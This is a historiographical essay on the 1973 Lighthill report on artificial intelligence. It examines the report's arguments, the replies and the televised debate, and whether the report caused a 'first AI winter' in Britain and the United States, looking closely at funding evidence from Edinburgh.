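# The Lighthill Report in Histories of the First AI Winter

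## What did the Lighthill report say, and what is meant by the first AI winter?

The Lighthill report, formally titled *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (Lighthill, 1973), is a survey of research in artificial intelligence (AI). Sir James Lighthill, Lucasian Professor of Applied Mathematics at Cambridge, wrote it in July 1972 for the Science Research Council (SRC), the public body that funded university science in Britain. The SRC printed it in April 1973 with four replies, in *Artificial Intelligence: a paper symposium* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill thought poorly of much of the field, and many later writers have named his report as a main cause of the "first AI winter", a slump in funding and confidence that they date to about 1974 to 1980.

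Accounts differ on how much the twenty-one-page Lighthill report damaged AI research. In *Brain boxes*, the Royal Society archivist Jon Bushell (2025) calls its impact "seismic" and writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly as a result. The historian Thomas Haigh takes nearly the opposite view in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM. He finds it unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one controversial laboratory set off an international collapse in funding, and he argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s.

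Historians disagree partly about what to count. The decade may look bad to one who follows the grants of a few famous laboratories but good to one who counts researchers. The report's effect is even harder to determine, because American science funding was changing for other reasons when it came out, many of them related to the Vietnam War. Evidence about Edinburgh also does not establish what happened at Stanford.

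### Categories A, B and C

Lighthill was an outsider to AI. The SRC's chairman had wanted an outsider to help the council judge a growing number of grant applications. Lighthill spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers, and he described the resulting report as a "highly personal view". He offered no costed recommendations. The published version omits all his specific comments on British projects, so the public read a judgement on AI worldwide.

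Lighthill sorted the field by motive. Category A, advanced automation, covered work meant to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters, recognising speech or proving theorems. His best example of success was DENDRAL, a program that used readings from a mass spectrometer (an instrument that breaks up molecules and weighs the pieces) to list a chemical compound's likely structures in order of plausibility. Category C was computer-based research on the central nervous system, such as simulating a network of nerve cells to test a hypothesis about the cerebellar cortex, part of the brain. Lighthill thought the aims of A and C were perfectly clear and distinct. He grouped A with computer science and control engineering and C with neurobiology and psychology, and thought neither category had much need of the other.

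Lighthill thought that whether AI was one subject therefore depended on category B. The letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", and he used "robot" in a special sense, to mean a device or program that mimics some human ability without doing a useful job. Examples included a chess program and a machine that used a camera and a mechanical hand to stack coloured blocks on a table. He thought such work could be justified mainly by the ideas it contributed to A and C, and that without this contribution AI was two subjects with a shared name.

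Lighthill concluded that workers in every category had promised too much, though those in A and C had some "respectable" achievements. He held A to a hard standard by comparing it with ordinary engineering. An automatic landing system for aircraft, built with classical control methods, already outperformed human pilots, and the British authorities had demanded proof of a failure rate below one in ten million before certifying it. By comparison, he thought handwriting recognition seemed out of reach and the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". He considered machine translation the most notorious disappointment, relying on a 1966 review by the US National Academy of Sciences.

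Lighthill judged category B much more harshly. He found reports from the world's hand-eye laboratories "all disenchanting" and said that general-purpose problem solvers had always performed poorly on actual problems. He concluded that the attempt to build "a true Bridge between categories A and C is not succeeding", which led him to doubt whether AI was a valid field. He also wondered whether men built robots to make up for being unable to bear children, a remark that did not help the report's reception.

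### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out the combinatorial explosion as the general cause of the disappointments. This means that the number of possibilities grows far faster than the size of the problem. If a program has *n* choices at each step and must plan *r* steps ahead, it faces *n* to the power *r* paths.

If a program can choose among 10 moves at every step, there are 10⁶, or one million, possible plans of 6 steps. A computer that checks 1,000 plans a second can check them all in about 17 minutes. There are 10¹² possible plans of 12 steps, which would take the same computer almost 32 years. A computer ten times as fast could search only one step further in the same time, which is why Lighthill did not expect better hardware to rescue the field.

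Programmers already had a partial remedy in heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing which paths to ignore. If a heuristic leaves only 3 of the 10 moves to try at each step, the 12-step search shrinks to 3¹², or 531,441 paths, and takes about nine minutes. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked, but it bothered him that people had to supply them. In chess, people wrote the formula that scored each position, and the computer added speed and reliability. Even then, the best programs played only as well as an English county club player. He found that programs did well "when and only when" their makers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow domain. He saw no sign in this that anyone was close to a general intelligence.

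Lighthill added a postscript on SHRDLU, a recent program that had made many researchers more hopeful. Terry Winograd described it in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). SHRDLU conversed in English about blocks on an imaginary table. It carried out commands to stack them, queried commands that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about the present and past state of the table. Lighthill warmly praised the thesis for its originality and its prose, but he thought it contributed mainly to psycho-linguistics, the study of how people process language, and so to category C. He said that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been just sufficient for a slow conversation about blocks, and that any attempt at a much wider subject would run into the combinatorial explosion.

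Lighthill forecast "fission" over the next twenty-five years. Work in A would join the industries that used it, work in C would join psychology and neurobiology, and a few robot projects would move into one or the other. The rest of B would lose prestige, "from which a diminution of funding will ultimately follow". He expected this to happen slowly and across the world. Lighthill was therefore predicting a slump, which complicates the claim that his report caused one.

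### The published replies

Stuart Sutherland, professor of experimental psychology at the University of Sussex, wrote the longest defence of B. He took B to mean "basic" research, whose aim was to find the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they occur in animals or are useful in industry. On this view, B did not have to be justified by its contribution to A or C, though it had supplied them with most of their new concepts and the list-processing languages in which they wrote their programs. SHRDLU rested on ten years of such work. AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and one of their aims was to find out how to express knowledge as heuristics. Nobody could yet say whether heuristics would cope with very large bodies of knowledge, and Sutherland thought Lighthill's doubts on that point "almost an act of faith". His criticism seems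 fair, though he had no evidence that heuristics would cope either.

Donald Michie, who founded the group that built robots at Edinburgh, rejected Lighthill's categories outright. He wrote that robots were test equipment, as wind tunnels are for aircraft designers. The bridge between aeronautics and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, he argued, not the building of wind tunnels. AI's counterpart to aerodynamics was a theory of intelligence, which was still at a primitive stage. Michie also complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans without inviting their opinions, and questioned why he had not asked to see the robot work when he visited Edinburgh.

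Roger Needham of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory basically agreed with Lighthill, and he most sharply criticised the claims by Sutherland and others about the by-products of B. He called backtracking, in which a program undoes a failed step and tries another, a technique "of much antiquity". Sutherland had also described the idea that a program cannot finish with a sentence's grammar before it starts on the meaning as a recent insight, but Needham had first met that idea sixteen years earlier, when it was already not new. Still, he wrote that it would be "disastrous" for the SRC to decide that AI deserved no support, and equally disastrous to give it privileged access to money, because the label covered too varied a set of activities for any single policy.

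Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh but in a separate unit for theoretical psychology, shared Lighthill's doubts about robotics as technology. He valued AI for what it revealed about human thought. His one stated disagreement was that Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for the subjects that AI might enrich. Bushell, who credits him with coining the term in this reply, places him "firmly on Lighthill's side". This is slightly too simple, because Longuet-Higgins also expressed sympathy for Sutherland's version of B and wanted room for research on general problems that recur across the cognitive sciences.

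The SRC had thus printed two defences of B, one rejection and one reply that partly agreed with each side. Sutherland, the report's chief critic, though enthusiastic, judged that much British work on basic AI was about seven years behind the main American laboratories, and that it would not be worth spending a large sum such as £1,000,000 on it at once. He wanted Britain to train young researchers in America, buy a suitable American computer and give generous support to the few people who deserved it. Michie disputed the low opinion of British work, but Sutherland's judgement could have given the council a reason to be careful.

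### McCarthy's review and the television debate

John McCarthy, who directed the AI laboratory at Stanford University, made the most damaging criticism from abroad. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, completed in March 1974, he objected that Lighthill's scheme had no place for the field's main scientific activity, which was to study information and problem solving independently of applications and of how animals or people solve problems. McCarthy argued that the method of solving a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". If so, the study of problem solving can belong to neither A nor C, and judging B as a bridge between them does not address it. Lighthill could still have answered that such a subject existed but was making poor progress,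 but that would have been a different argument from the one he published.

McCarthy also discussed the example of the automatic landing system. He argued that landing an aircraft on a clear, straight runway with radio guidance does not require AI, but that finding an unprepared dirt strip, telling it from a road and avoiding cows would. He also criticized his own field under the heading "Did We Deserve It?", accusing colleagues of making a computer do something new without explaining how the program worked or what anyone had learned from it. He called the field "only moderately successful" so far.

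He had debated Lighthill on television the year before. Cole (2017), a curator at the Science Museum in London, describes the BBC's *Controversy* series as putting a speaker with a contentious thesis before a panel of opponents and an audience in the lecture theatre of the Royal Institution. The BBC billed this programme as *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. McCarthy, Michie and the neuropsychologist Richard Gregory opposed him. The *BBC TV* page of AIAI, University of Edinburgh (2017), which offers the recording, dates the debate to June 1973, though other accounts give 9 May.

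McCarthy's notes for the occasion survive as his *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973). His best point in them is that machines as intelligent as humans may take a long time to make, so twenty-five years is too soon to call the field a failure. In reply to the complaint that AI researchers played with toys, he compared chess in AI to the fruit fly in genetics, a small and convenient thing to experiment on, and asked whether Lighthill would prefer to do genetics on elephants. He thought chess also showed why experiments mattered. Lighthill had assumed that a chess program's skill lay in how it scored positions, as had the first programmers until they learned from experience that programs usually lost because they had examined the wrong lines of play.

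The BBC's editing of the film does not seem to have helped or hurt Lighthill. McCarthy (1974) wrote to the producer afterwards and called the editing fair. His "minor grumble" was that the BBC had kept his dig at Lighthill but cut the remark it answered, in which Lighthill said that his own subject, hydrodynamics, was also to some extent played out. McCarthy thought the remark could have helped viewers from other sciences calibrate Lighthill's pessimism about AI.

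### "AI winter", a phrase from 1984

None of these people spoke of a winter. The phrase "AI Winter" comes from a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which the association's magazine printed the next year as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). AI was then attracting a lot of money. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened the panel with a worst case set five years in the future, which he did not think likely. In it, the big American and Japanese government programmes collapse, every start-up fails, large companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said that "some" called this condition the "AI Winter", so the expression was already in use.

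Nobody on the panel applied the phrase to the 1970s or mentioned Lighthill. As precedents, speakers cited machine translation and an American programme on speech understanding that had ended in the mid-1970s. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the US defence agency that was the main funder of American AI, said that when the speech programme ended "the bulk of the AI program stayed intact", though he was relying on what others had told him. The panel's silence about Lighthill is weak evidence, since its members were American and were worrying about the future. Still, several of them had worked through the 1970s and did not cite his report as an earlier warning.

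Writers widely agree that an AI winter began in the late 1980s. Haigh observes that they have increasingly added an earlier "first" winter, from 1974 to 1980, and he traces this habit more to online summaries, including Wikipedia, than to scholarly history. Accounts of the first winter usually include three American events alongside the Lighthill report. The ALPAC report of 1966, which Lighthill had cited on machine translation, led American agencies to withdraw most of their funding for that work. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited US defence research funding to work with a military purpose. DARPA, called ARPA until the early 1970s, cut some of its support for university AI research in about 1973 and 1974.

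## How do standard histories of AI place the report beside ALPAC, the Mansfield Amendment and the DARPA cuts?

Historians of AI mention many of the same events but connect them differently. Some say the Lighthill report did damage only in Britain. Others describe British and American crises at about the same time, and a few claim that Lighthill's criticisms also helped to redirect American funding. The last claim is the hardest to prove, because it needs evidence that American officials acted on the report.

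Several of these writers use "AI winter", if at all, for the slump at the end of the 1980s rather than for the 1970s.

### A British setback

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, contains one of the most quoted sentences about the report. As others quote the 2010 edition, the report "formed the basis" for the government's decision to stop funding AI at most of Britain's universities. This is a strong claim, but it is only about Britain. In a passage quoted from the 2003 edition, Russell and Norvig describe an AI industry that grew to billions of dollars by 1988, and they put the period "called the 'AI Winter'" soon after that. This was more than a decade after the British funding decision of the 1970s.

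Jim Howe, one of the Edinburgh researchers whom Lighthill listed in his report, used the word differently. In his history of AI at Edinburgh, which some citations date to 1994 and others to 2007, he wrote that the report caused a "massive loss of confidence in AI" in the British academic establishment and, to a lesser extent, in the American one. He thought this "so-called 'AI Winter'" lasted a decade. Howe's winter is therefore a loss of confidence among academics, mainly in Britain. It also does not match the dates 1974 to 1980, since a decade from the report runs to 1983, when the Alvey programme began to fund AI research on a large scale.

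### Two crises at about the same time

Nilsson (2010) wrote *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* as a participant in the history it covers. He had worked in the field for fifty years, many of them at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), whose AI centre he directed in the early 1980s. He begins his chapter on the period's funding by remarking that support for basic research "grew and then waned a bit".

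He starts with the Mansfield Amendment of November 1969 and then says that ARPA became DARPA on 23 March 1972. He then turns to "the other side of the Atlantic", where British researchers "experienced their own funding crisis". He writes that Lighthill's report led to a "substantial curtailment" of AI research in the United Kingdom, and that one casualty was the work on FREDDY, Michie's robot at Edinburgh.

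Nilsson never says that the report influenced DARPA. He comes closest at the end of the chapter, where he writes that DARPA's move to short-term applied research, "together with the Lighthill report" and other criticism, made basic research difficult for a few years. He is listing separate causes, but a hurried reader could take them for one international event. In a later chapter he describes the pressure on AI researchers under George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975. He attributes it to the agency's managers and their wish for military results, and does not mention Lighthill. Nilsson was reporting to DARPA on his own project that year, so he was well placed to notice if officials were citing the report, though he may not have known what they read.

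He leaves ALPAC out of this story, citing the 1966 report nine chapters earlier in his account of early work on language. He also calls the decade from roughly 1975 to 1985, which covers nearly all of the supposed first winter, "boomtimes". He writes that the amendment and the Lighthill report caused difficulties for *basic* research, but that the promise of applications "sustained overall funding levels from both government and industry". His section headed "The 'AI Winter'" is about the mid- to late 1980s.

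Daniel Crevier's *AI: The Tumultuous History of the Search for Artificial Intelligence* (1993) seems to be the source of much of the more dramatic material about the United States. Later writers cite page 117 for both Lighthill's effect on British research and DARPA's impatience with American researchers. The roboticist Hans Moravec told Crevier in an interview that people at DARPA had spoken of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their two-million-dollar-a-year contracts "to almost nothing". Moravec blamed his colleagues, who he said had promised DARPA too much, delivered less, and then felt unable to promise less in the next proposal than in the last. If he was right, DARPA had a reason to cut its grants that did not depend on the Lighthill report.

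### A chain from Lighthill to DARPA

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing, describes in some detail how the Lighthill report might have affected the United States. Its chapter on AI says the tightening began inside ARPA. Lawrence Roberts became director of IPTO, the agency's computing office, in 1969 and gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line, which exposed it to more scrutiny from the Defense Department and Congress. The council calls the Mansfield Amendment the most important outside development reinforcing this change and presents the Lighthill report as a "further impetus".

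In the council's account, the report raised questions about AI funding in the United States, and the Defense Department responded by setting up a panel, the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI programme. The panel included some of the field's major figures and raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. Its work informed Heilmeier, who was then a senior official in defence research and later ran DARPA. DARPA then moved money from robotics to research tied to military missions. The robotics cuts hurt SRI in particular.

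The council's evidence for this sequence is thin. The chapter rests largely on published accounts and interviews, and its authors acknowledge that they drew little information from the records of funding agencies. For the effect on DARPA they cite a single work, published by the sociologist James Fleck in 1982. In a footnote, they add that not all leaders in the field agreed with Fleck, and they quote Saul Amarel's view that the report "didn't affect this country". Amarel's remark is a recollection and does not settle the matter either, but a historian who relies on the chapter for this sequence should also report the footnote.

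The National Research Council writes that under Roberts, DARPA's AI funding to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", although the agency demanded more interim reports and more tangible results. The council also argues that the turn to military relevance eventually brought AI more money, and it titles this part of the chapter "Shift to Applied Research Increases Investment". The account does not mention ALPAC by name, even though the council had published the ALPAC report.

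The AI researcher Michael Wooldridge gives a more recent version of the chain in a popular history. In his Communications of the ACM column, Haigh cites Wooldridge for the story that the Lighthill report caused British support to collapse and then inspired American funders to ask harder questions. This version is looser than the council's, because it involves no panel or named official, and it is also harder to check.

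| Work | Events, in order | What the Lighthill report caused | A winter in the 1970s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig* | Machine translation, Lighthill | End of state support for AI in most British universities | No, it came after 1988 |
| National Research Council | Mansfield, Lighthill, DARPA's shift | A Pentagon review, then less DARPA money for robotics | No |
| Nilsson | ALPAC (in a separate chapter), Mansfield, Lighthill, DARPA's shift | Curtailment of British AI research | No, "boomtimes" from about 1975 |
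| Wooldridge* | Lighthill, then doubts among funders abroad | Collapse of British support and harder questions elsewhere | Yes |

*Known through quotation or summary by other writers.

### Why participants tell the story through funding

People who worked in AI, or journalists who interviewed them, wrote many of these books. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, notes a "surprising absence" of survey histories of AI by professional historians of science, though he lists several good studies of narrower subjects. Two decades earlier, the National Research Council had complained that few histories of the field used manuscript records and that most relied on published papers, journalism and interviews. Nilsson, for example, was close to the events. Lighthill listed him in the report, and Agar found a letter about the affair that Nilsson and ten other Americans sent in May 1973 to Brian Flowers,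 the chairman of the SRC.

Haigh writes that Wooldridge, Nilsson and Margaret Boden, whose *Mind as Machine* appeared in 2006, all organised the story of AI around changes in government funding. Their closeness to events does not explain this choice because, as Haigh points out, scientists who write history usually concentrate on ideas and leave money to professional historians. He suggests that the focus on funding reflects how the field worked. Early AI was concentrated in a few well-connected laboratories, needed large and expensive computers, and produced little that a company could sell, so a few officials could determine whether a laboratory succeeded or failed.

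The same concentration may have distorted the field's memory. Any cuts by DARPA fell hardest on the laboratories that had received the most from it, and Haigh argues that people from those laboratories were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. His example comes from Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think*, which he calls the first major history of AI. Speakers from a handful of famous institutions gave most of the nine invited papers at the 1977 international AI conference, although the field had grown from ten pioneers in 1956 to nearly 1,000 registrants. The book appeared in 1979, near the end of the supposed winter, yet the passage Haigh quotes describes growth. A researcher at a newer university might have remembered the decade quite differently from one at Stanford.

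The story also appeals emotionally to insiders, because it lets them criticize themselves and still think well of the field. They can admit, as Moravec did, that researchers promised too much, but also say that the research was interrupted before it had a fair chance. Michie later wrote that the report had led to an experiment being "killed in mid-trajectory" and called the result "an outrage". Nilsson quotes him at length and then observes that, "counter to Lighthill's assessment", AI techniques soon found practical uses. The image of a winter followed by a thaw suits this account because it implies that the field was alive all along.

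An explanation based on the state of the science would be less comfortable. Haigh notes that by 1975 critics were increasingly challenging the methods of the field's founders. Computer scientists had begun to classify problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the problem. When AI researchers applied this analysis to planning, learning and game playing, they repeatedly found that their central problems were NP-complete or worse, which meant that nobody knew a general method that would stay fast as the problems grew. This gave researchers a reason for pessimism independent of Lighthill's report, though it supported his point about the combinatorial explosion.

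Haigh seems right to blame online summaries for the label and dates of a 1970s winter; Nilsson and the National Research Council use neither. His explanation is less convincing for the claim that Lighthill changed American policy. Fleck made that claim in 1982, two years before the panel on the "AI Winter", and the council repeated it in 1999. Online writers therefore did not invent the link between Lighthill and DARPA, but they did attach it to a winter with fixed dates.

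### Wikipedia's "AI winter" article

Wikipedia's article on the AI winter shows how this happened. When Haigh quoted it in 2023, it listed two major winters, in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. By 2026 its editors had changed the end of the second to 2000 but kept the dates of the first. The article also lists "smaller episodes", including the failure of machine translation in 1966, the British reaction to Lighthill in 1973 and DARPA's cutbacks in 1973–74. It therefore treats the usual causes of the first winter as separate, smaller events. None of the listed episodes begins between 1975 and 1986, which leaves most of the first winter without any event.

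The British part of the article wrongly says that Parliament asked Lighthill to evaluate AI research. Lighthill wrote at the start of the *Lighthill Report* that the chairman of the Science Research Council had commissioned it, and Wikipedia's separate article on the report correctly names the council. The mistake turns a research council's request for advice on grants into a parliamentary inquiry. The article also says that the report led to the "complete dismantling" of AI research in the UK. "Complete" is too strong even on the article's own evidence, because the next sentence says that research continued at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Edinburgh was the home of the robot project that Lighthill's critics most wanted to defend.

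The American part relies heavily on the National Research Council's chapter but changes its meaning in two places. The editors write that the Mansfield Amendment required DARPA to fund "mission-oriented direct research, rather than basic undirected research". In the chapter, those are the words of the sociologist Fleck, describing the effect of the Lighthill report and the American panel. The amendment itself required a "direct and apparent" relationship to a military function. The editors also cite the chapter for the statement that by 1974 "funding for AI projects was hard to find", but the chapter contains no such finding.

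The article is also inconsistent about the end of DARPA's speech understanding programme, one of its main examples of American disappointment. It says that the programme ran for five years and that its teams demonstrated their systems in 1976, but also that DARPA cancelled a contract worth three million dollars a year in 1974. In the National Research Council's account, Roberts committed three million dollars a year for five years and hoped for five more. The teams demonstrated their systems at the end of the first five years, and people disagreed about whether the programme had met its goals. DARPA then declined to fund the follow-on, which was a setback for researchers but a milder one than a cancellation halfway through.

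The editors also apply the word "winter" retroactively. They introduce two members of the 1984 panel as researchers who had "experienced the 'winter' of the 1970s", although nobody on that panel used the word for the 1970s.

The article now also includes Haigh's objection. After describing the American cuts, it says that they affected only the major laboratories and the largest projects, and it quotes at length his argument that the number of people interested in AI kept growing. But its introduction still lists 1974–1980 as one of two major winters.

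## What did the report change in Britain?

The Lighthill report could most easily have done harm in Britain, because the council that commissioned it also paid for much of the research it criticised. The evidence for Britain is also better. Agar worked from Lighthill's papers at University College London and Michie's at the British Library, which include letters from before, during and after the inquiry.

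### Why Flowers asked for it

On 20 September 1971 Brian Flowers, the SRC's chairman, used the phrase "plausible charlatans" in a letter to Lighthill about AI. Lighthill probably inferred that the council was unhappy with the field. Agar argues that the SRC gave "a preliminary steer" to a report that only looked independent.

Some of the grant applications the inquiry was meant to help judge were expensive. Edinburgh was pressing for a DEC10, the American computer most US researchers used, according to an overview published with the *Lighthill 1973 Report*. Bushell adds that Sussex also wanted American hardware, and that the cost seems to have worried the SRC.

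In *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, Howe (2007), who ran one of the Edinburgh research groups, attributes the Lighthill review to his colleagues' quarrels. By his account, Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots, while Longuet-Higgins and Gregory wanted to use computers to understand the mind. They joined forces in a single department in 1966, with a large SRC grant, but disagreed about the nature and aims of AI from the outset. They also fell out over administration and access to computers. When Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, the university split the department into separate ones under a steering committee, but this did not help. Howe writes that news of the discord reached the SRC, which responded by inviting Lighthill to review the field. Howe knew the quarrels at first hand but was less well placed to know the reasons for the SRC's decision.

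Haigh goes further in his Communications of the ACM column, writing that the report was commissioned "with the specific intent of justifying the withdrawal of funding" for Michie's laboratory. He cites Agar's article in the same paragraph, but the "preliminary steer" described there is much weaker. The chairman could have been sceptical of the field, and even hoped for a bad review, without having decided to close the laboratory.

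Some circumstantial evidence supports Haigh. Edinburgh was Britain's most important centre for AI, so doubts about British AI were largely doubts about Edinburgh. Agar also records that Flowers planned to chair a small group on the subject, and none of the six other members Agar names worked at Edinburgh. But one of the six was Sutherland, who later wrote the longest defence of AI in the published symposium, and he would have been an odd choice if Flowers had wanted only a pretext. The letters show that Flowers was suspicious of the field, but Haigh's claim about his intent remains an inference.

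Michie (1990) objected to the procedure in *Lighthill 17 years on*. He pointed out that the SRC's own Computing Science Committee had reviewed the subject and, in its June 1972 report, had named machine intelligence as one of three long-range topics that deserved more support. He wrote that Flowers had personally commissioned Lighthill after reading a draft of this review, and had never referred Lighthill's report to the full council. Formally, then, the SRC was still committed to expanding machine intelligence.

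Michie got part of the sequence wrong. He wrote that the council had already published its review when Flowers turned to Lighthill, but Flowers's letter predates the review by nine months. Michie's papers also contain thirty-five pages of what Agar describes as Flowers's submission to the SRC, which a contact had passed to Michie, so the council may have seen more than Michie acknowledged. Still, the SRC was receiving conflicting advice from two sources, and the hostile guidance may have reflected the views of Flowers and a few advisers more than a settled policy.

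### Practical problems and academic rivals

Lighthill had his own reasons for disliking category B. Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. He had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's aircraft research centre. He had delayed a famous 1952 paper on aerodynamic noise by sixteen months to rewrite it so that engine designers would understand it. He also believed that a successful school of applied mathematics needed members in close contact with the places where people used its results.

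Lighthill had already applied this principle to fusion research, an expensive field. In 1966 he and Frank Jones, of the electronics company Mullard, wrote a minority report against the fusion research at the Culham Laboratory. According to Agar, Lighthill judged AI in much the same way. Lighthill thought Category B served nobody outside AI.

Michie was also interested in industry, which is a difficulty for this reading. In 1969 he and Howe had set up Conversational Software Ltd to sell POP-2, the programming language their colleagues had developed. Howe thinks it was probably the world's first spin-off company from AI research, although its development costs outran demand. Agar notices the problem and asks, without settling the question, whether Lighthill did not know about this work, ignored it or set it aside.

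Agar also found that Lighthill's three categories closely resemble a diagram in a report Michie wrote for the SRC several years earlier. Michie drew the field as a dumb-bell, with advanced computer science and automation at one end, computer-based research on the nervous system at the other, and a "bridge" between them marked with a question mark. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his categories from Michie, directly or indirectly. The important difference is that Michie put machine intelligence inside the automation end, near the bridge, whereas Lighthill put robot-building on the bridge itself, so it had to be justified by what it contributed to the fields at either end.

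The sociologist James Fleck had offered a different explanation in 1982, based on AI's position within universities. Agar quotes him as writing that AI's concentrated talent, its "surfeit of publicity" and above all its preference for research over teaching made enemies in departments with heavy teaching loads. On this account, the Edinburgh group was vulnerable regardless of what Lighthill believed about applied science.

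The two explanations are compatible. Agar's account better explains why Lighthill wrote what he did, since Lighthill did not belong to any of those overworked departments. Fleck's helps explain why so few people in British universities defended the field against the criticism.

### The break-up at Edinburgh

Michie dates the "axeing" of his FREDDY robot project to February 1973, two months before the SRC published the report. The report had been circulating privately among government departments and agencies, and the debate in print and on television came too late to save the project. Michie also describes a "mass exodus" of trained researchers, most of whom found jobs overseas, but he gives no numbers.

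The SRC seems to have ended a large project, but robotics research continued at Edinburgh. Williams, Galanos and Yang's *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* dates the second version of the robot, Freddy II, to 1973–1976. Freddy II used a camera and a mechanical hand to assemble toy wooden models from a heap of parts. Members of the team then developed RAPT, a language in which a programmer describes how objects should fit together instead of specifying each movement of the arm. The University of Edinburgh's *Robot memories* page lists publications on RAPT up to 1983.

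The University of Edinburgh reorganised its AI research in 1974. A committee under Norman Feather had consulted people inside and outside Edinburgh and recommended that the research continue in a single Department of Artificial Intelligence. Bernard Meltzer, who worked on automated reasoning, became its head, and Howe succeeded him in 1977. Michie moved to a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit, cut off from most of his former colleagues, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex.

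It is hard to say how much of this Lighthill caused. Howe attributes the Feather review to the earlier structure's failure to calm the senior staff, who had been quarrelling long before Flowers wrote his letter. Bushell suggests that Longuet-Higgins probably left sooner because he refused to defend the department's work against Lighthill. The report seems to have aggravated a dispute that might have split the group anyway.

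By 1979 the new department had only four academic staff, which Williams and colleagues mention as a sign of the "lean time" after the report. The number was low partly because Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, who worked on the theory of computation, had moved to Edinburgh's computer science department that year, so Britain did not lose them.

### How much money disappeared?

A table of SRC grants to AI before and after 1973 would help to settle the matter, but none has been found. The people who describe the cuts give no totals either, so the size of the fall is unknown.

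Their testimony is also less independent than it seems. Howe's description of a decade-long loss of confidence reappears in almost identical words in the overview published with the *Lighthill 1973 Report*, which adds that the loss extended to the funding body. Williams and colleagues say they based their chronology heavily on Howe. These three accounts should probably count as one, by a man who was there and led the department that had to deal with the consequences. They also describe a loss of confidence, which does not measure how much spending changed.

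Alan Bundy, a separate witness, had arrived at Edinburgh in 1971 as a young researcher. In the abstract of a talk, *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019) recalled "a drastic reduction in funding" in Britain and across the world. He is a good source for how the 1970s felt at Edinburgh but a weaker one for the rest of the world. He is also imprecise about dates, writing that the SRC invited Lighthill in 1973 to prepare the report. Bushell, who made a similar judgement, was writing half a century later from the Royal Society's collections and cites no accounts from the SRC to support it.

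Michie gives the fullest description of how the money was restricted. He writes that officials would support the "machine" wing or the "brain" wing, leaving the middle "frozen". A project could win a grant as automation or as psychology, but not as category B work. Michie had lost more than anyone from the report and was still angry about it, so his phrase "wholesale shut-down" should be treated with some caution. His account of the two wings is more credible, because it matches what the report recommended.

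The available evidence does not support the textbook claim that the government ended AI funding at most British universities. None of these witnesses describes such a decision. Britain also had only two main AI research groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex, so most universities may have had little funding to lose. In July 1979 the MP Ian Lloyd asked whether the government would encourage a re-evaluation of AI research. The minister replied that the SRC "regularly assesses its support for research on artificial intelligence" and had just begun a review of work relevant to robotics (Hansard, 1979). The SRC was therefore still funding some AI six years after the report, though the minister did not say how much.

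Agar revises the usual account of why Lighthill wrote the report, but not the usual account of the damage it did. He treats a "dramatic slowing down" of research as fact, though he did not set out to measure it, and notes that others have held the report to be a major cause.

### Work that continued

Some of Edinburgh's most influential research dates from these lean years. Prolog is a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules in a form of logic and the computer searches for answers. It is based partly on a method of automated proof that Robert Kowalski and Donald Kuehner published at Edinburgh in 1971. In 1977 David Warren and his colleagues described a Prolog compiler, a program that translates Prolog into instructions a machine can run directly. Williams and colleagues credit the compiler with making the language's widespread use possible. The compiler ran on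 a DECsystem-10, the kind of American machine that Edinburgh had been asking for before the report.

Bundy's group used Prolog to work on the combinatorial explosion. Their program, MECHO, solved school mechanics problems stated in English or in logic. It used "meta-level" inference, reasoning about which rules were worth trying before it applied them. This was the kind of general research on controlling search that did not fit Lighthill's scheme, though it did not refute him, since school mechanics is a narrow domain.

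The new department also taught undergraduates, which its predecessors had not done. It offered a course in computational modelling in 1974–75, an introductory course in 1978–79 and a joint degree with linguistics by 1982. Its staff published their teaching material as a book in 1978. If Fleck was right that other departments resented AI for doing research while they taught, these courses removed one grievance. Teaching also gave the field a more secure place in the university than a large research grant could.

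Work on the mind continued under other names. To support a doctoral programme in cognitive science, the department lent staff and money to the School of Epistemics, an interdisciplinary group that Longuet-Higgins had founded. This was close to what Lighthill had wanted for category C, and he could reasonably have seen it as a success.

### Second thoughts in 1982

In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer wrote a new assessment of British AI research, in which they recommended strengthening Edinburgh with a "significant upgrading of its staff and facilities". Agar found their paper in Lighthill's files beside letters between Lighthill and John Kingman, who chaired the SRC's successor. Lighthill had consulted both men ten years earlier, and Needham had basically agreed with his report, so he had no reason to exaggerate the harm. The recommendation is therefore good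 evidence that Edinburgh had become too small, but it does not establish why.

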